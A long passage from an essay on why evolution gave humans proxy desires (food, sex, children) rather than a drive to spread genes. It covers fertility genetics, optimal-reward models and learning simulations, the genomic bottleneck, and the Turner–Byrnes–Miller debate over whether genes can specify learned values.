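The lower figure has some support from a 2015 study by Felix Tropf and colleagues, which estimated from the DNA of British and Dutch women that common genetic variants account for about 10 percent of the variation in number of children. The full genetic influence is probably larger, since this estimate leaves out rare variants. Twin studies often give higher figures, but a study of Danish twins by Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues found that the size of the genetic influence differed between generations and between men and women. Some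 genes may have no effect on the number of children when nobody limits births but a large effect once people can choose.

Finding the genes has been slow. In a 2016 study, Nicola Barban and colleagues used data on number of children from about 343,000 people and on age at first birth from about 251,000. They found 12 places in the genome associated with one or the other, which together explained less than 1 percent of the variation. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues raised the count to 43, using data from almost 786,000 people.

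Selection favors any disposition that leads to more births under present conditions, which might include impatience with school or carelessness with contraceptive pills as well as a stronger wish for children. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, genetic variants associated with more education became slightly rarer because people who carried more of them had fewer children. The change was about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade.

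There is also direct evidence that selection can change the age at which people have children. Milot and colleagues (2011) studied a French-Canadian island population before industrialization, in which women who had their first child younger had greater fitness. Over 140 years, the average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22, and Milot and colleagues attribute part of this to genetic change. In rich countries, the average age has since risen much faster than it fell on the island. Having children early also increases fitness less today than it did there. Goodman and colleagues point out that in a population below replacement, a family line that has children earlier but doesn't have more of them will only shrink sooner.

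Birth rates also respond far faster to changing conditions than to genetic change. The rise that the 2013 forecast relied on has reversed. The American total fertility rate was 2.12 in 2007 and has since fallen by 0.55. At a heritability of 0.1, selection would take more than five generations to undo that drop. In national and international projections, rates stay below replacement in countries where they have fallen that low, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025).

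Habits that parents teach their children could raise birth rates sooner than genes could. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have large families, and most of their children stay in the community. Their population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now. But such habits can change within a generation or two, as they did among the Hutterites, whose families are now much smaller than they were in 1950.

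### Do people want children?

Birth rates can fall even when people want children. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 45 percent of American adults thought that the ideal family had three or more children. Kaplan and colleagues argue that American fertility fell below replacement mainly because people with a lot of education delay having children, not because they want fewer than two. They study, establish a career and take longer to choose a partner, and by then some cannot conceive as many children as they planned. Because contraception is reliable, few couples have more children than they intend, so the average falls below what people want.

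For some people, a child is a goal in its own right rather than a side effect of sex. Couples have conceived more than ten million children through in vitro fertilization since 1978, often at considerable expense and after several painful failures. Tooby and Cosmides's account allows for people having this goal.

People can want children very much without wanting to spread their genes. A sperm donor can father dozens of children while giving up almost nothing, yet sperm banks have to pay men to donate. Many couples adopt unrelated children and love them as their own. Most parents of two stop there, although in the Uppsala data a third child would have raised their estimated fitness by about half. Learning this would not make many of them want another baby, because they have the family they wanted.

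Low fertility is therefore strong evidence against the bolder as-if claim, which covers modern conditions. It is also evidence against the pursuit claim, because people who know how conception works choose to have few children. It is much weaker evidence about how strongly people wanted children in the past. When food and breastfeeding set the interval between births and few couples tried to prevent pregnancy, a woman who hoped for two children and a woman who hoped for eight would have had about the same number.

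## Why selection installs proxies for fitness

Small families in rich countries suggest that few people strongly want to spread their genes. Selection has instead left people with strong desires for food, sex, status and the company of their own children. The things they desire are proxies for fitness. A proxy is something that a mechanism tracks or seeks because it was correlated with fitness in the past, as sweetness was with energy. A direct desire for fitness seems like a simpler design, and several biologists and economists have tried to explain why selection did not produce it.

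### Feedback that comes too late

*Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) argues that an animal cannot learn by trial and error which acts are good for its fitness, because the effects emerge over generations and no individual lives to see them. A forager who tries an unfamiliar root learns within seconds how it tastes and within a day or so whether it makes her sick. Its effect on the number of her grandchildren takes decades to appear. By then she has eaten thousands of other meals, and she can't know how many grandchildren she would have had without the root.

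Births come sooner than grandchildren, but they are not much better as feedback. Samuelson and Swinkels's *Information, evolution and utility* (2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 percent of the time. An animal with no inborn interest in sex would have to work out that a birth resulted from sex months earlier, even though sex usually doesn't lead to a birth. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares this kind of problem to running a business when the only feedback is whether it eventually goes bankrupt. The owner cannot tell which of the millions of decisions that contributed to the outcome mattered.

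Chance makes it even harder for a parent to learn from its own offspring which option is better, because it has so few of them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine an individual choosing between two options, which could be two diets. On diet A it has two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. On diet B the probabilities are reversed. Suppose an animal tries each diet once, then sticks to whichever produced more offspring, picking at random if they tied. It will settle on the worse diet a third of the time, whereas an animal born with a preference for A will never do so.

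Animals born with the preference go on to average 5/3 offspring, and those that experiment average 14/9. This 7 percent difference is enough to double the ratio of the first type to the second in about ten generations. More trials improve an animal's choice only slowly. An animal that tried each diet nine times would have about 27 offspring along the way and would still choose wrongly about one time in thirteen.

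Selection doesn't run short of data in this way, because it acts on thousands of animals over many generations. Each animal inherits the result without repeating the trials.

### Instructions written in advance

The biologist Richard Dawkins described the position of genes in similar terms in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Genes act by controlling which proteins a body makes, which is too slow to direct an animal's behavior from moment to moment. They can affect its decisions only by helping to build its nervous system beforehand. Bibliomania's *Chapter-by-Chapter Anaylsis* of the book quotes his summary: "Genes are the primary policy-makers; brains are the executives." Dawkins compared genes to the author of a chess program, who can't help once a game has begun and so has to supply in advance a mixture of specific knowledge and general hints, such as not leaving the king unguarded.

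The economist Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, uses chess to explain why such hints concern means rather than ends. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, could examine every combination of moves only a few moves ahead, usually too few to see who would win. It therefore scored the positions it reached, partly by the pieces left on the board. A programmer can estimate a piece's value from many finished games by measuring how much it adds to the chance of winning. The program then plays for good scores without seeing the end of the game. In this analogy, the pleasure of eating corresponds to the score of an intermediate position, and the lives of ancestors correspond to the finished games.

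Economists call such a set of scores a utility function. It assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an individual wants it. Scores need far fewer instructions than fixed reactions. To choose correctly between any two of 20 foods, an animal could inherit a separate rule for each of the 190 pairs, or it could inherit 20 values and pick the food with the higher value.

Scores also leave room for learning. Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) analyzes the two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two gambling machines with unknown odds. In Robson's version, the machines dispense something like food, and each amount supports a certain rate of reproduction. An individual who inherits the right value for each amount and follows a simple rule of thumb does as well as possible in the long run, whatever the odds. Robson also proves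 that any rule that does this well for all possible odds must behave as if it contained those values.

The individual in this model inherits the value of food and learns where to find it. Real animals can be good at this kind of learning. In 1978 the biologists John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor let great tits choose between two sources of reward with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some reward early on to find out which source was better, and came within 5 percent of the theoretical maximum. They could do this because they saw the result of each attempt. If the reward had instead been surviving chicks, the birds would have died before they had learned much.

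Robson compares natural selection to the owner of a firm and the animal to its manager. An owner who cannot be present sets the manager's incentives and leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows the local conditions. This is only a metaphor, since selection has no plan.

### Why the means have value of their own

Suppose an animal knew exactly how each of its acts affected its chances of leaving descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this animal would do best if it wanted only descendants. Liking food for its own sake would only distort its decisions, for example by making it stay to eat when it should leave. They argue that real animals have desires such as hunger because no real animal is so well informed.

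In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. It succeeds, for example by surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It cannot observe these probabilities directly and has only estimates of them. Success is worth 1 to the animal, and the act of accepting is worth an additional amount y, which stands for an inborn liking. If δ is the estimate of p minus the estimate of q, the animal accepts when

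y + δ > 0

The liking that leads to the most success is the one for which

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The animal is at the threshold between accepting and refusing when its estimated advantage δ is exactly −y. The second equation requires the true advantage to average zero in those cases, so that the animal starts to accept just where accepting becomes advantageous. If its estimates are accurate, the best y is zero.

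In one of their examples, an animal decides whether to eat. It can see exactly how likely it is to succeed if it eats, and this chance varies evenly between 0 and 1. If it doesn't eat, its chance is always 1 in 3, but its impression of that chance is random, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average it believes it would succeed half the time without the meal, so it turns down too many meals. The best inborn liking for eating adds 1/3 to the meal's apparent value. This raises the animal's success rate from 50 percent to 52.5 percent, compared with 55.6 percent for an animal that knew the true chances. The liking therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost to bad information.

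A desire corrects an animal's errors, so its strength should depend on how much the animal would otherwise get wrong, as well as on how valuable the desire's object was to ancestors. Where the animal already understands the consequences, there is nothing to correct. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that an animal that likes sex, and knows which behavior leads to it, does not need to like courtship as well. Where an animal's own information is almost useless, the best urge is close to irresistible. They give the example of blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds and have hardly ever had a good reason to put off for longer.

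Selection could in principle improve the animal's knowledge instead of adding a liking. But making animals like carrots a little more takes only a small genetic change, whereas inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take a great many changes, and the genome can hold only so much information. Samuelson and Swinkels also show that better general reasoning does not solve the problem as long as the animal must use one rule to interpret many kinds of evidence.

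The same logic may explain why temptation depends on what is in front of someone. Ancestral hunters could often tell whether a particular trip would be dangerous. After several good years, they could not tell whether a famine was coming, so they were worse at judging whether they could safely skip a meal. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection should therefore have made food hard to refuse when it is at hand, while leaving the decision to go hunting more open to reasoning. This fits the common experience that cashews are hard to ignore on the table but easy to leave in the pantry. On this account, the inner conflict was useful in ancestral conditions too, and isn't simply a result of modern abundance. The argument is plausible, but other theories of self-control predict the same behavior, and everyday examples cannot show which theory is right.

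### Weighing reasoning against taste

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary paper, give a simple formula for how much an animal should rely on inherited information and how much on its own. A simplified case shows how it works. An animal estimates the value of a food in two ways. Its own reasoning gives an estimate t, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. The taste of the food gives an estimate s, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, because over many generations selection has tuned how sweetness translates into value. If the two kinds of error are independent, the most accurate combined estimate V weights each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

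V = λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ = (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/3²) = 0.9

Taste therefore gets 90 percent of the weight and reasoning gets 10 percent. For the foods the animal evolved eating, this weighting has a typical error of 0.95, compared with 1 for taste alone and 3 for reasoning alone.

Now the animal meets a sweetener with no food value at all. The sweetener scores 5 on taste. The animal reasons correctly that it is worth 0. The combined estimate is

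V = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

The animal still values a worthless substance almost as highly as its taste suggests, although its reasoning was exactly right.

If sweeteners became so common that the errors of taste had a standard deviation of 9, the best weights would reverse to 10 percent for taste and 90 percent for reasoning. An animal using those weights would value the sweetener at only 0.5. But an animal can't discover the new weights in its lifetime, because it would have to compare taste with true effects on fitness, which it cannot observe. This may be why people in the study by Lieberman and colleagues kept responding to years of living together even when they believed that a sibling was adopted.

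Rayo and Robson express this as a utility function in which an individual wants offspring but also dislikes departing from an inherited target. The dislike counts λ/(1 − λ) times as much as the loss of offspring from an equal departure from the true optimum, or nine times as much with the weights above. The individual would care only about offspring if its own information were perfect, and only about the target if the inherited information were perfect.

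They illustrate the difference with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger because a hiker has to cross so many, yet hikers worry more about polar bears. People rarely have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so inherited fear can be strong and inflexible. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on conditions that only the hiker can see.

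These models explain why a well-designed animal would desire the means to fitness, but they do not show that the human mind contains anything like a single utility function. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticizes Robson for neglecting other ideas in evolutionary research, such as specialized mental mechanisms and quick rules of thumb, and argues that human behavior looks rather different once these are considered. This criticism matters more for economists who want to derive rational choice from evolution than for the claim about proxies, because a rule of thumb such as "eat what is sweet" relies on a proxy just as much as a utility function does.

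### Rewards for a limited learner

Computer simulations allow researchers to search for the best desires directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They kept the reward separate from the program's fitness, which they counted over its whole life. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives the highest expected fitness for a particular learner in a particular range of environments:

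r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here h is the complete history of a learner that uses reward function r in one of the environments, and F is the fitness of that history. The definition leaves it open whether r* resembles F.

In their first experiment, the learner lived in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations changed between lives but not during them. Eating satisfied the learner's hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty learner couldn't eat, and after each drink it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at every step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned rewards to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

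Rewarding only eating, the one thing that counted for fitness, did very poorly. Many reward functions beat every function that depended on hunger alone, and all of the better ones gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. The best function gave −0.05 for being both and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some functions kept the learner free of thirst for much more of its life, but it then spent too little time eating.

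The larger set of reward functions included those based on hunger alone, so its best function could not have done worse than the best hunger-only one. It did clearly better in the experiment by penalizing thirst, which had no direct effect on fitness. A likely explanation is that a learner rewarded only for eating gets no encouragement to drink until it has happened to drink, cross the grid and eat before becoming thirsty again. The penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately, though the learner still has to find the water.

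A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Each environment held two boxes, and the learner could get food only by opening a closed box and eating on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the learner could gain no fitness in that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes. Learners with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and began eating at a high rate as soon as food appeared. Learners with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes were useful.

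Both worlds were tiny, and the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on. With unlimited time, the learning algorithm would find the best behavior for whatever reward it received, and a reward for eating would be enough. Thirst and curiosity helped because the learners' lives were too short for that. Learners with better algorithms or longer lives should need them less.

The method also works in a much more complex setting. Gwern describes a 2018 system by Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind, in which programs learned to play capture the flag in a three-dimensional video game. The result of a match gives very little information about which of a player's many actions were good, so each program learned from internal rewards for events during the game, such as capturing a flag. Meanwhile, the researchers' procedure replaced poor performers in a population of 30 programs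 with altered copies of better ones, which adjusted the internal rewards according to which programs won. The rewards could mislead a program into collecting points while its team lost, but selection on winning then worked against those rewards.

### Creatures that understand reproduction

People can learn from more than their own offspring, because they can watch their neighbors, remember their grandparents and reason about causes. Someone who could observe nine otherwise similar neighbors on each of Robson and Robalino's diets would choose the better diet about twelve times in thirteen, without having 27 children. So the delayed-feedback argument is weaker for humans than for other animals.

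It still applies to most decisions people make. The diets in that example produce an enormous difference of 25 percent in the number of offspring. Detecting a 1 percent difference takes almost 80,000 people in each group, as calculated earlier. Nobody could learn how much to sleep, which friend to trust or how much salt to eat this way, though such small effects add up over a lifetime. Someone who wanted only to spread their genes would have to rely on appetite and affection for these decisions, or make them badly.

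People understand that having more children usually means having more descendants, and the Uppsala data confirm it. For decisions about how many children to have, a direct desire for descendants would therefore lead to more descendants than the proxies people have. Tooby and Cosmides go too far when they write that a goal such as maximizing fitness is "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system," because a person can decide to have as many descendants as possible and plan for it sensibly. Even this goal is a proxy, since it leaves out help to relatives, but it is a close one. The economists' version of the argument is more cautious and fits better. In their models a desire for fitness is possible, and its usefulness depends on how well the individual understands the world.

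Humans have understood something about reproduction for a very long time, yet they have not evolved a strong desire for descendants. One reason is that it would have added little. In Rayo and Robson's model, inherited desires combined with local information already lead hunter-gatherers to the best available choice, so selection has nothing to improve. Their model is idealized, but as the previous section explained, wanting more children probably made little difference to family size before couples limited births. A stronger desire for descendants might also have done harm. A woman who cared only about having descendants, and wrongly believed that fasting would make her fertile, would have done better to follow ordinary hunger.

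Selection also needs variants to work on. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that it proceeds by small adjustments to existing desires. People probably differ genetically in how much they enjoy babies, and selection can increase that enjoyment a little at a time. But a wish to spread one's genes would require the idea of a gene, which nobody had before the nineteenth century.

Even if a suitable variant existed, selection would not have had enough time to make it common. Suppose one person in a thousand carried an allele that made them want more descendants, and carriers had three children while others had two. In the simple model used earlier for a 1 percent advantage, the allele would spread to half the population in about 17 generations, or a little over 400 years. In most of Europe and North America, birth rates began their long decline only about five generations ago.

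## How much the genome can specify

Time and the genome's information capacity both limit which desires selection can install. Every animal grows its brain from a single fertilized cell, whose genome holds very little information compared with the brain it helps to build. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) named this gap the genomic bottleneck.

### Counting the bits

The human genome is a string of about three billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits of information and the whole string about 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is less than a gigabyte. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections, or synapses. Recording where one connection leads means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore need

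10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

A list of the connections between neurons in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if the rest of the body needed none of the genome. The list would also leave out how strong each connection is.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, make a similar comparison for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They round the genome to 10⁹ bits and estimate that a list of the cortex's connections would take at least 10¹⁵. They add that biologists had long known of the mismatch, citing papers as far back as Roger Sperry's in 1963. Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, whose first version came out a year before Zador's paper, call it the "genetic information gap." Even at only one bit per synapse, they calculate a total of 10¹⁴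 bits, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list its neural connections. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible pair needs 302², or about 91,000, bits. Its genome holds about 2 × 10⁸ bits, over 2,000 times as many. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but a human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times as long as ours, would be about 15,000 times too small to list a human brain's connections.

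### Short rules for large circuits

A genome that cannot list a brain's connections can still contain rules for making them. If a million neurons sit in a square grid, each connected to its four nearest neighbors, a list of the connections would take about 80 million bits, but the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" fits in a sentence and works for a grid of any size. Real brains seem to use several kinds of rules. Neurons carry surface proteins that help growing fibers find the right partners, and many regions repeat a similar small circuit. Some structures in the visual cortex can organize themselves through use.

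The genome's limited information restricts how complicated the shared part of the brain's wiring can be, not how many connections it includes. The grid rule, for example, would give everyone an identical grid, however large. Nachev and colleagues conclude from the information gap that the brain's detailed wiring must differ from person to person, but the gap doesn't imply this. They have better evidence from a circuit of about 30 neurons in the lobster's gut, which Eve Marder has studied for decades. Different lobsters produce the same rhythm with different settings of their neurons.

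A short rule can specify a very complicated network if something else supplies the missing information. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, which takes an enormous number of games to follow. Similarly, an animal that inherits a way of learning can get much of its wiring from experience.

Neither learning nor a grid or repeated module can explain how a spider builds a web soon after birth. The harder question is whether a short description can produce a network that is already good at a particular job.

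### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tried this with artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units, also called neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts these strengths, or weights, until the network gives the right answers. The researchers trained a large network to read handwritten digits and used a much smaller one to stand in for the genome. The small network took the labels of two neurons in the large network and produced the weight of the connection between them. Each label had ten binary digits, like ten molecular tags that a cell either has or lacks. Running the small network on every pair of neurons generated the whole large network.

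The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as possible, replaced the large network's weights with these approximations, and repeated the process. After 500 rounds, they tested a newly generated large network, without training it, on new images. They also did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of things such as airplanes and cats. Guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

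| Task | Size of large network | Size of small networks | Compression | Accuracy untrained | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network's size here is how many adjustable numbers it has. When the researchers shuffled the weights that the small network had generated for the digit task, accuracy dropped to 10 percent. The small network had therefore captured a specific arrangement of connections, not just a useful mix of strong and weak ones.

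These ratios are far below the 600,000 or so that a human brain would need. On a video game, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks should compress further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. The small network therefore need not grow much, but this does not show that the resulting large network would still work at the size of a brain.

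The method also differs from evolution in that the weights the large network learned in each round changed the small one, as if an animal's experiences rewrote its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian and unrealistic. Their results show that compact descriptions of capable networks exist, but not that natural selection could find them.

The researchers had hoped that compressing a network through a bottleneck would keep its most general features and so help it learn. This mostly failed in the simplest tests. The compressed networks for recognizing photographs started ahead but then improved no faster than networks trained from scratch. Weights compressed from the digit network gave no advantage in learning to recognize clothing and, if anything, slowed it slightly.

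The bottleneck worked better when the two tasks had more in common. Weights generated from the photograph network helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did, although the small networks that generated them held 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first two layers, the generated weights worked better than the copied ones. Transferring only the last two made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers seem to pick up features that most images share, while the last layers are specific to the original categories. In another test, networks controlled a simulated cheetah rewarded for running fast. Ordinary networks often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, but networks compressed about fivefold ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

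Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, had used rules closer to real development. In their model, each neuron expresses certain genes, and the strength W of the connection between neurons i and j depends on how the products of those genes interact:

Wᵢⱼ = Σ Xᵢₐ · Oₐᵦ · Xⱼᵦ

Here Xᵢₐ is how strongly neuron i expresses gene a, Oₐᵦ is the affinity between genes a and b, and the sum is over all pairs of genes. If neuron i expresses gene a at level 2, neuron j expresses gene b at level 3, and the affinity is 0.5, this pair of genes adds 3 to the strength. In the most compact version, a neuron's position determines which genes it expresses. About 160 numbers then generated a network of about 620,000 weights that read more than 80 percent of digits correctly, a compression of about 4,000-fold. But a non-biological method that builds the weights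 from random patterns did about as well at the same size, so the result is better evidence of how easy it is to read digits than of how brains develop.

Animals have to act on what happened a moment ago, which takes memory, unlike recognizing an image. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another and can therefore hold information over time. In one task, the network saw a stream of ones and zeros and had to report whether the sum of the last n digits was odd or even, for every n up to a limit. The researchers raised the limit one step at a time, each time adding a copy of the same module of neurons. A small network generated the connections between the modules.

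With modules of 80 neurons, each new link between modules has 6,400 connections, so training the links directly means learning 6,400 more numbers for each one. The small network that generated the links hardly grew as more were added. The links it generated were similar across modules, and with modules of fewer than 60 neurons they withstood random disturbance better than directly trained links did. Some of the small networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values. Hamidi and colleagues trained the small network by standard machine learning methods rather than simulated evolution, and they also trained other parts of the large network. Their work therefore shows that a compact rule can wire up a working memory, but it does not test what a network can do at birth.

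### What animals can do without learning

Animals can do a great deal at birth. A foal walks within hours. Mice take cover from a looming shadow, as they would from a hawk, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Zador reports that mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

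Shuvaev and colleagues use a simple model to show why selection would favor such abilities. If c is the share of an animal's decisions that are correct and α is how much mistakes matter, the chance p that it is still alive changes at each step according to

p(t + 1) = p(t) · [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Suppose α is 0.1. An animal that is right 94 percent of the time from birth has a 94 percent chance of surviving ten steps. One that starts out guessing and is right 10 percent of the time has a 39 percent chance if it learns nothing during those steps. Learning is worth the risk when the environment varies too much for an inherited answer to be reliable. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the local groves are.

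Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. Rats are born with a tendency to map their surroundings, using neurons that each become active in particular places. The map appears the first time a young rat explores outside the nest, but which neuron stands for which place depends on where the rat goes. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom.

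These examples suggest that genes can specify more than crude reflexes despite the bottleneck. A small part of a genome is evidently enough to make an animal build something as complicated as a burrow or a web.

### Neither a blueprint nor a program

Many biologists reject the idea that a genome stores a compressed plan of the animal, though counting bits may suggest it. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) explains what is wrong with the usual metaphors. The parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of the building, but no part of the genome corresponds to the left ear. A blueprint also doesn't describe how to build anything. "Program" captures the fact that development happens in steps, but it wrongly suggests explicit instructions that cells carry out in order. "Recipe" is better, because a baker relies on chemistry and physics that the recipe doesn't mention, and no two cakes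 come out the same.

Supporters of developmental systems theory go further and treat the genome as one inherited resource among several, alongside the cell, the environment and, in some species, culture. Mitchell and Cheney find this view too vague to build models with. They propose instead that the genome resembles the compressed middle layer of certain neural networks, which learn, for example, to generate new pictures of horses without storing any particular picture. No single number in that layer represents a leg, but together the numbers make the output look like a horse. On this view, evolution compresses information into the genome, which the embryo decompresses as it develops.

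Research on how cells turn genes on and off also supports the critics of the program metaphor. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* reports that barely 2 percent of the human genome consists of genes in the traditional sense. Hundreds of thousands of other stretches, perhaps millions, help regulate them. One stretch may affect several genes, and the same regulatory protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another. In her 1983 Nobel address, the geneticist Barbara McClintock called the genome "a highly sensitive organ of the cell."

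The bottleneck remains, because the bit count limits how many different brains could result from differences in DNA alone, whatever the DNA does. But it doesn't limit what else an animal gets from its parents and surroundings, and a genome that relies on chemistry, physics and a predictable environment has much less to specify. Cosmides and Tooby similarly argued in the 1980s that the genome can omit any information that every child will reliably encounter.

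Mitchell and Cheney also note that even genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions develop differently. If so, a given idea need not involve the same neurons in any two of them.

### A desire with no fixed address

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner used this kind of variation to argue that the genome cannot specify some desires, even those that would take very little information to describe, because it cannot encode in advance where in the brain the relevant learned concepts will form.

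Suppose selection favored people who feared death as such. The simplest mechanism would be a circuit that produces fear whenever a person thinks about death. But people learn the concept of death in childhood, and which neurons encode it depends on their experience. The genome would have to connect the circuit to those neurons without being able to specify in advance which they will be. Turner thought the same was true of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or whether someone else has higher status.

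Genes can help build a circuit that responds to sweetness or to something like a baby's face, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye, tongue and nose are in predictable places. Turner concluded that people inherit fairly simple machinery attached to such signals, and that most human values develop from it through learning.

The argument is about where a concept is located, not how much information the genome can hold, and these two limits apply to different cases. The worm's genome has ample room to list its connections, but if worms formed concepts in unpredictable places, a longer genome would not help to find them. A spider's web takes a lot of information to describe, but genes can specify how to build it because the spider can use sensory and motor nerves that are always in the same place. Turner's conclusion that the inherited machinery is simple is therefore too strong,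 since genes can specify something quite complicated if it depends on signals with a fixed location.

Turner considered the possibility that concepts form in predictable places in the brain, as the area for recognizing faces roughly does. But the brain's functional areas develop very differently in people blind from birth, so their concept of a person is presumably somewhere else. If caring about others depended on a circuit connected to the usual place, they should care less about other people, and they don't. Turner first put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought at less than 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after a discussion with another researcher, and then lowered it to 3 percent.

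### Inherited rewards and learned values

Turner built on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. The learning part includes the cortex. Genes lay out the cortex's large-scale wiring, which makes some areas likely to learn some kinds of pattern, but its detailed content comes from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited circuits that produce rewards, such as pleasure at a sweet taste. These circuits can change with age without any learning, as when sexual desire increases at puberty.

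On this account, a person might inherit circuits that make some landscapes pleasant, but no one inherits a love of a particular river. Someone with those circuits might come to love the Charles River after growing up near it in Boston and having a first kiss there. Byrnes guesses that describing the inherited reward circuits, which he does not regard as crude, would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything one adult likes would take millions or billions.

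The research on siblings described earlier fits this division well. No one is born with a concept of a particular brother. Simple cues, such as living in the same home for years, direct strong feelings toward a person the child must get to know through experience. Researchers disagree about how much of the cortex starts out unspecialized, and the answer affects how many learned values need this kind of explanation.

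### Do heritable values refute the argument?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope had revived the idea of the mind as a blank slate. He pointed out that genetic variants build slightly different brains, and the variants that build better-working brains spread, so selection never has to translate a finished brain back into DNA. Nobody can trace how thousands of genes build a finger, but fingers evolved. In Miller's view, the difficulty of imagining how genes could produce a fear of death is a poor reason to think they can't.

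Miller is right that selection has made people afraid in situations where death is likely, and Turner agreed. They disagreed about what selection can build to produce that fear. Turner's argument is about development, where a circuit that responds to heights, sudden noises and pain is much easier to build than one that responds to the idea of death.

Miller's main evidence was that values are heritable. A 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, found an average heritability of 0.49. Political values are about 40 percent heritable, and studies have also found some heritability in religious and moral values. Growing up in the same family usually makes much less difference. This is strong evidence against the view that the mind starts out blank and gets its values from parents and culture.

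Heritability is much weaker evidence about how genes affect those values. A trait counts as heritable no matter how genes affect it. Miller's list of heritable traits includes compulsive internet use, though no one has inherited a circuit for recognizing the internet. Genetic differences in how strongly people respond to novelty, or how easily they get bored, will lead them to use it differently. Byrnes adds that heritability tends to rise between childhood and adulthood, which makes sense if people gradually find the ideas and ways of life that suit their inherited rewards. Heritability is also a poor measure of genetic influence on traits that everyone shares. Genes build ten fingers in nearly everybody, but differences in the number of fingers are often due to accidents, so the heritability of that number can be low.

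A better test would look for genetic variants that change one abstract concern, such as a desire for power, and leave the rest of the mind alone. If these were common, the genome would have very fine control over learned concepts. Instead, as Miller himself explains, thousands of variants usually have tiny effects on each trait, and each variant affects many traits. We would expect this if genes act on values through general features of the brain, although height, which isn't learned, shows the same pattern.

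### Reaching a concept without its address

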